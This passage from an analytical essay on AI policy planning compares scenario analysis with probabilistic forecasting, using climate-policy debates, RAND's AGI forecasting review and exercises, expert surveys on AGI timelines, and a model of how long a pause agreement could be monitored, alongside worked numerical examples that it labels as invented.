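| Growth rates from 1% to 7% | 58% | 4% | 50-fold |
| Doubling times from 10 to 70 years | 17% | 1.75% | 6-fold |

Both rows cover the same economies, and ignorance gives no reason to prefer either.

This is a good argument against calling equal weights neutral but a poor one against all probabilities, because an economist who knows how fast economies have grown has evidence about which growth rates are more common. Assigning probabilities becomes difficult again when a new technology might break the historical pattern. Lempert and colleagues make a similar point about climate change, arguing that the twentieth century differed in important ways from the nineteenth and that officials may reasonably expect the twenty-first to differ again.

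Scenario analysis without probabilities still requires judgement. Lempert and colleagues think testing policies across many futures may be more subjective than probabilistic analysis, since officials must explicitly decide which futures to remain vulnerable to. They recommend ordinary probabilistic analysis where science can define the problem well or there are few ways to hedge.

### Between one number and none

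The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) described both positions and did not choose between them. By then, researchers had several ways to use probabilities without agreeing on a single set.

One option is to state probabilities within each storyline but not between storylines. Van Vuuren (2008) took this approach to the scenarios of 2000. A reader can learn how far emissions might vary in an A1 world without accepting anyone's estimate of how likely that world is. Similarly, forecasters could estimate how fast AI would improve with and without a treaty limiting training runs, and leave ministers to judge the chance of a treaty.

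Another approach is to keep a set of probabilities. Suppose a city's experts put the chance of a large rise in sea level anywhere from 15% to 40%. The city can build a high wall now, a low wall, or, as Lawrence and colleagues might suggest, a low wall on foundations strong enough to support a higher one later. The costs below are invented and include any flood damage. The last two columns are averages.

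| Plan | Cost if the sea rises a lot | Cost if it doesn't | Average at 15% | Average at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High wall | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Low wall | 40 | 0 | 6 | 16 |
| Low wall, strong foundations | 11 | 2 | 3.4 | 5.6 |

If the city considers only the first two plans, the experts' disagreement matters because the low wall is cheaper on average at 15% and the high wall at 40%. A cautious city could compare the plans at the probability that is worst for each, and would choose the high wall. But this rule gives a lot of power to the expert with the most extreme view, so someone has to decide whose estimates to include.

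The third plan is the cheapest at every probability in the range, so the disagreement doesn't affect the choice. This is the best argument for looking for flexible plans before arguing about odds. However, the plan's advantage depends on the city seeing the danger in time to raise the wall. If there is a 50% chance that the warning comes too late, the plan's average cost at a probability of 40% rises to 11.8, and the high wall is better again.

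Officials can also ask, as RAND's analysts did with Safety Valve, how high a probability would have to be to change the decision. In an earlier study of climate policy, Lempert and the climate scientist Michael Schlesinger charted which strategy was best for each combination of two probabilities, the chance of severe climate damage and the chance of high climate variability. The other uncertainties hardly affected the choice, so people who preferred different strategies knew which two estimates to debate.

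Experts need to supply much less for this than for a full probability distribution, but someone must still judge whether the real odds are above or below the threshold. An official who won't make even that judgement can't use the chart. A limited version of Schneider's demand for odds therefore seems right. Experts should say what they can about the few probabilities that would change a decision and give ranges where they disagree, but they needn't give numbers for everything else.

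### How scenarios and forecasts affect readers

Both sides of the dispute make claims about how people react to scenarios, but few experiments have tested them. Phadnis (2017) found only three earlier experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgement, all with students. Two tested its effect on confidence and reached opposite conclusions. In the third, people who used scenarios were less influenced by how a question was worded and rated their own decisions as better, though such ratings are weak evidence that the decisions improved.

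Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) ran a more direct comparison in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*. They asked participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery that balanced several objectives under great uncertainty. Columbia University's plan for the research, also titled *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, describes the task as setting catch limits for a hypothetical fishery. All participants used software that encouraged them to explore many varied strategies. One version of the software presented the future as a forecast with best-estimate probabilities, and the other as scenarios.

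The two groups explored the strategies in similar ways, but people who saw scenarios were significantly more likely to choose strategies that performed well across the whole range of futures. Gong and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the attention these participants paid to the worst futures.

This is good evidence that presentation affects choices. Whether the scenario group chose better depends on how much the probabilities could be trusted. Suppose one strategy earns 100 in 19 futures out of 20 and nothing in the other, while a second, more robust strategy always earns 80. The first earns 95 on average, so choosing the robust strategy wastes money if the odds are reliable and a bad year is survivable. But the robust strategy may well be the better choice if the odds are guesswork or one bad year would wipe out the fish.

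As in the experiment, officials planning for AI will probably think harder about disasters if they read scenarios than if they read a forecast. But the experiment gave participants a set of futures and strategies and had them choose alone. AI officials have to find their own, and they negotiate with ministers, companies and other governments. The experiment also can't show how people react to futures they consider absurd, and many officials may consider superintelligence absurd.

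Tetlock found the opposite danger in experiments reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked people knowledgeable about a country to judge the probabilities of its possible political futures, such as Canada holding together or Quebec leaving. Participants then worked through more detailed scenarios of how each outcome could happen, and judged the probabilities again. The more detailed possibilities seemed more likely to them, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. Open-minded forecasters, who usually had better records, were more susceptible to this effect than those committed to one big theory, apparently because they found more of the scenarios believable.

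An invented example shows how this could affect a decision about AI. Suppose a ministry will build a safeguard at once if the probability of early AI reaches 50%. An expert initially puts early AI at 45% and late AI at 55%. Participants in a workshop then describe three separate routes to early AI, which the expert rates at 25%, 20% and 15%, or 60% in total. They describe no routes to late AI, and the expert leaves it at 55%. The estimates now add up to 115%, and scaling them back to 100% puts early AI at 52%. The ministry would therefore build the safeguard at once, even though the workshop added no evidence.

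This finding applies to AI more directly than the fishery result, since AI forecasters often write or read detailed scenarios before giving their odds. None of the five British scenarios for 2030 includes a stall, so reading them helps an expert imagine further progress but not an end to it. A workshop that concentrated on power shortages, wars and regulation could have the opposite effect.

Scaling the numbers back to 100% does not correct the error, because the side with more stories still gets too large a share. A ministry can do better by asking experts for their probabilities, and recording them, before showing them any scenarios. If it asks again afterwards, it should have them work through the routes to late AI in as much detail as the routes to early AI, and ask anyone whose estimate has changed what new evidence they learned.

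## RAND: turning AI forecasts into plans

RAND, where Bankes and Lempert developed exploratory modelling, now studies how the US government should prepare for AI. Its researchers review other people's forecasts and run exercises in which officials respond to an imagined crisis. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews AGI forecasts and advises planners to treat them as "scenario-structuring tools, not point estimates to optimize around".

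Language models wrote most of that review. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 turned the lead researcher's outlines into drafts, which the four human authors corrected. The authors found references to papers that did not exist, wrong dates, and claims stronger than the sources justified. Each author then checked every reference, but at least one misreading remains, concerning the survey of AI researchers described below.

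### From a date to a set of contingencies

Planners who use forecasts to structure scenarios prepare for several futures instead of optimising their plan for a single estimated date. Sarma and colleagues want these futures to be plausible, consequential and challenging, and especially ones that nobody has prepared for. They compare this to defence planning, where military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is.

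The RAND researchers give several reasons for not relying on the forecast dates. Nobody can score forecasts of AGI until it arrives, and small teams built the most influential models with little outside checking. An older analysis of 95 predictions about AI found no difference between experts' forecasts and everyone else's. People also forecast different events: the first time a capability exists in a laboratory, its wide use, or a measurable effect on the economy. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

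Sarma and colleagues therefore sort forecasters by their theory of progress instead of averaging their dates. "Scaling maximalists" think more computing power will produce AGI by the early 2030s. "Paradigm shift advocates" think AGI needs new ideas, which could take until the 2050s or later. "Economic skeptics" accept that AGI might come early but expect it to change the economy slowly. Officials can test a plan against each theory, because a plan made for the average date might not work under any of them.

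The comparison with defence has limits. Schneider's objection to climate scenarios applies here too, because a government dividing a budget between Taiwan, pandemics and AI needs some idea of the odds. Sarma and colleagues themselves rely on probabilities when they treat the general move towards earlier dates as one of the most robust signals.

Sarma and colleagues are less convincing when they call the difference between AGI in 2027 and in 2030 "of limited operational consequence". The ministry in the earlier examples needs 36 months to build its safeguard, which is the entire gap between those dates. They concede that many of the preparations they recommend would come too late under the shortest forecasts.

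### 2047 or 2116

Many of these discussions draw on *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey that Grace, Stewart and colleagues ran in autumn 2023 and published in final form in a journal in 2025. They received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those they contacted. They asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do the same for every occupation.

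| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can outperform people at every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Machines can outperform people in every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so the second milestone should arrive with the first or soon after it. Grace and colleagues told both groups, "Think feasibility, not adoption." Sarma and colleagues therefore misread the second milestone when they explain the 69-year gap by saying that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the technology.

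Grace and colleagues acknowledge that some respondents may have ignored that instruction. The questions also differed in other ways. Before giving a date for all occupations, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, then name a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought obstacles to mind. Only the group asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

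Even with the same definition, the form of the question affected the answers. Half the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the milestone. The other half gave its probability by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For machines that outperform people at every task, the 50% date was 17 years away with the first form and 34 years away with the second, or roughly 2040 and 2057. Sarma and colleagues put such effects at 10 to 15 years, slightly less than the 17-year gap here. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally, and the well-known date of 2047 depends partly on that choice.

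Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, so they could report a 10% date as well as a median. People usually cite the median for such machines, 2047, but the 10% date was 2027. A planner choosing futures to prepare for should look at both.

### Where estimates stand

Newer surveys disagree even more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers that the LEAP panel gave in April and May. The experts' median date for AGI was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047, both assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert saw an 80% chance of that, which implies only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and moves the experts' 50% date to roughly 2057. The panel was also predicting when most of its members would agree that AGI existed, which could be later than its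 arrival.

In the same survey, the experts predicted the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had measured a model at 3.1 hours.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a much earlier median date, 2030, for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task. It comes from a different group, people who had volunteered to forecast AI progress in 2025. Their forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public attention. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals who expect such systems by 2040 and fear the consequences. People who expect such AI soon probably volunteer for these surveys more often, so this median is a poor guide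 to what AI researchers generally believe.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026, the AI Futures Project's own forecasters all expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. Experts quoted in *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) say that superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as the following year. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, which may not hold. More than half of the AI researchers in a survey described in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

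The recent record supports the forecasts with earlier dates. Todd found that company leaders' predictions for the next six months would have been fairly accurate if read as predictions for the next six to 18 months. Still, someone planning in December 2026 faces credible forecasts that differ by more than twenty years.

### Working through a trigger

Planners who can't settle on a date can decide in advance what evidence would change their plans. Sarma and colleagues suggest two such triggers: AI independently completes software projects that take several weeks, or AI automates more than half of AI research. Either would require planners to revise scenarios that assume slow progress.

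Elsewhere in the review, they warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. They argue that AI has already passed professional exams and outgrown difficult benchmarks without much change in policy, and that the right response depends on circumstances. The two pieces of advice are compatible if a trigger prompts policymakers to reconsider policy but leaves the response open. But policy may have changed so little because no government had committed itself to anything beforehand, which would be an argument for trip wires.

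The research trigger could be close, since AI was already doing 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August, on the GovAI paper's figures. It is also vague. "Half of AI research" could refer to hours, tasks or results, at one company or at all of them. Here is an invented version that the ministry could use:

- **Indicator:** the share of research at the leading company that AI does with only high-level supervision, as an independent auditor measures it each quarter.
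- **Threshold:** a reported share above 50%.
- **Action:** an emergency build of the safeguard, at a cost of 3.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that progress is fast. In that case, the true share is now 60% and the ministry will lose 10 unless it acts. Otherwise progress is slow, the true share is 40%, and there is no loss to prevent. The auditor's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

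| Threshold | False alarm if progress is slow | Missed alarm if progress is fast | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 2% | 2.00 |
| 50% | 16% | 16% | 1.57 |
| 60% | 2% | 50% | 2.00 |

Building regardless of the evidence costs 3, and never building also costs 3 on average. The 50% trigger costs roughly half that. A false alarm wastes 3, and a missed alarm costs an extra 7. If the possible loss were 100 instead of 10, the best threshold would fall to about 37%, and the ministry would have to accept a false alarm in most slow futures.

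The ministry still needs a probability to set the threshold, but that probability doesn't have to be very accurate. An official who gives fast progress a 10% chance would set the threshold at about 57%, and one who gives it a 60% chance would set it at about 44%, only 13 points lower.

The ministry could wait for a second quarterly report and average the two. Each kind of error would then fall from 16% to 8%, provided the auditor's errors are independent, and the average loss would fall to 1.23. But the build would start three months later. If the delay adds more than about 1.2 units of damage when progress is fast, the ministry should act on the first report.

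The indicator is the weakest part of the plan. Companies hold the data, and Sarma and colleagues expect them to be reluctant to share it. Sarma and colleagues also point out that more automation might be needed just to keep progress at its present pace. The auditor should therefore measure the pace of progress too, or the ministry could spend its money on a warning that means very little.

### Forecasts that depend on a decision

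Sarma and colleagues argue that officials often ignore forecasts, partly because they can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether a policy would change it. They recommend conditional forecasts, which estimate what would happen under a particular investment, strategy or treaty.

Some existing forecasts are conditional on an event instead. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the LEAP panel considers a world of rapid AI progress, with over a million fewer deaths from certain diseases and a ten-year rise in life expectancy. Such forecasts help officials judge what is at stake, but not which policy would bring about those benefits.

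Forecasts that do depend on a policy can mislead in a less obvious way. In this invented example, emergency controls on AI halve the risk of disaster whether AI turns out to be dangerous or fairly safe:

| | Chance | Risk without controls | Risk with controls | Chance the government adopts controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is dangerous | 30% | 40% | 20% | 90% |
| AI is fairly safe | 70% | 2% | 1% | 10% |

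Suppose someone asks a forecaster how likely disaster is if the government adopts controls on AI, and how likely it is if the government doesn't. The correct answers are about 16% and 4%. The controls look harmful because governments mostly adopt them when AI is dangerous. To avoid this, the person should ask how likely disaster would be if the government did or didn't adopt controls on a fixed date, whatever the evidence looked like by then. The answers become about 7% with controls and 13% without.

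### One virus, ten exercises

RAND's "Day After" exercises start from a crisis and ask participants what the United States should do. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs of one scenario with 119 participants, including senior officials, analysts and specialists. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

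Because the scenario stayed the same, differences in the advice came largely from the participants. Shenk and colleagues found that recommendations consistently depended on whether participants thought AI merely adds to existing biological threats or transforms them, and whether they preferred to restrict AI models or pursue the people who might misuse them. Recommendations also depended on what participants thought would deter or provoke an adversary, and how much scientific and commercial progress they would give up for security. Sarma and colleagues report a similar result from exercises in 2024 with a different scenario, where advice varied greatly with how participants defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

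This helps forecasters choose what to estimate, since they can't estimate everything. If officials would restrict AI models only in a future where AI transforms biological threats, the government should ask specialists how likely that future is. An exercise can also expose a missing capability before anyone needs it. The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning.

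The exercises don't measure how likely such a virus is, because the designers wrote its escape into all ten. The choice of scenario also affected the priorities. Participants facing an AI-run attack on the banks would be unlikely to have put biological surveillance first. Ten sessions are also too few to estimate officials' views precisely. If eight of the ten groups had favoured restricting models, the share among similar groups could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%, and RAND's participants were not a random sample. Even a popular recommendation could be a bad one, because participants could not see how their choices would affect a real pandemic.

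### When someone reuses a probability

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies how long the United States and a rival could keep an agreement to pause AI development. It takes several figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. In that example, the period from automated coding to AI that surpasses top experts lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The chance is about 40% under a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it.

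In the original, these figures are the group's judgements. Gan calls them "illustrative scenario inputs" and adjusts his equations to reproduce them. He also treats 75% as the top of a range and reports results for 25%. Citing his model as independent support for the 75% would be circular, because he fitted the model to that figure.

The model also shows how the risk is spread over the 18 months. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger, measured as accumulated hazard, falls in the last three months, which makes the chance of catastrophe in the first 15 months about 29%. If the hazard were spread evenly, that chance would be about 69%. The total is 75% either way, but a government deciding when to stop would treat the two cases very differently.

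Gan's main result concerns cheating during a pause. Both countries keep installing chips, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumes development can catch up. In his example, the lagging country would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.74 months two years later. Given the costs he assumes, enough monitoring to deter cheating is worthwhile only while catching up takes at least 6.89 months, which stops being true at month 18.9.

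The decimal place comes from the arithmetic and doesn't reflect knowledge of the future. The initial 12 months is another judgement from the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the costs himself. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. The broader lesson is that a pause may become harder to police as computing power grows, and that cheaper monitoring helps. This matters for the AI Futures Project's own *Plan A*, whose pause lasts five years. Gan's result of "about 19 months" is exploratory, and a minister would be wrong to treat it as a forecast.

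### The Brookings criticism

In *The Rise of the Futurists*, a Brookings Institution paper, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) warn that imagined scenarios can keep people from thinking about probability. Frightening stories lead people to confuse what could happen with what is likely to happen. Tetlock found that extra detail makes a story seem more likely. Officials can also become attached to one scenario, and an agency that commissions a story about a threat may come to see that threat as more probable.

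Montgomery and Nelson's best example comes from RAND itself, where 90% of the scenarios for nuclear war in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, which was highly unlikely. They cite the argument that planning for such attacks put weapons on hair-trigger alert and left leaders little time to think, which made accidental war more likely. In this case, preparing for a harder scenario created a new danger, which complicates Sarma and colleagues' claim that such preparation often produces tools that also work in easier scenarios.

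The best reply is that people who think in probabilities make the opposite mistake. Montgomery and Nelson also describe this mistake, saying that before September 2001 American agencies thought a plot to use aircraft as weapons was so unlikely that they failed to act on warnings about it. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening and would cost 1,000. Preventing it is worth up to 10. Officials who round 1% down to zero will spend nothing, while those who follow the "one percent doctrine", which treats a 1% threat as a certainty, will spend up to 1,000.

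Exercises can also teach lessons that hold regardless of how likely the scenario is. Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise that simulated a smallpox attack, revealed that hospitals had no spare capacity and that state and federal authorities would clash. Those problems would matter in any serious epidemic. Montgomery and Nelson accept that exercises have this value, and recommend using several scenarios, including ordinary ones, and involving experts in the technology.

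Their advice on keeping scenarios realistic has aged less well. They wanted writers to avoid heroic assumptions, such as the idea that "humankind will soon hit the 'singularity'". An agency that followed this rule in 2020 would have left out futures that several prominent forecasters now expect within a year or so. Deciding which scenarios are realistic involves judging how probable they are, and that judgement can be wrong for the same reasons as a forecast.

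Officials can limit both mistakes by asking whether each measure would still be useful if the scenario never happened. Better biological surveillance would detect natural outbreaks too, so a government can justify it without knowing the odds of an AI-made virus. Restricting AI models would slow useful research and do little against a natural pandemic, so officials need an estimate of those odds to decide whether to do it.
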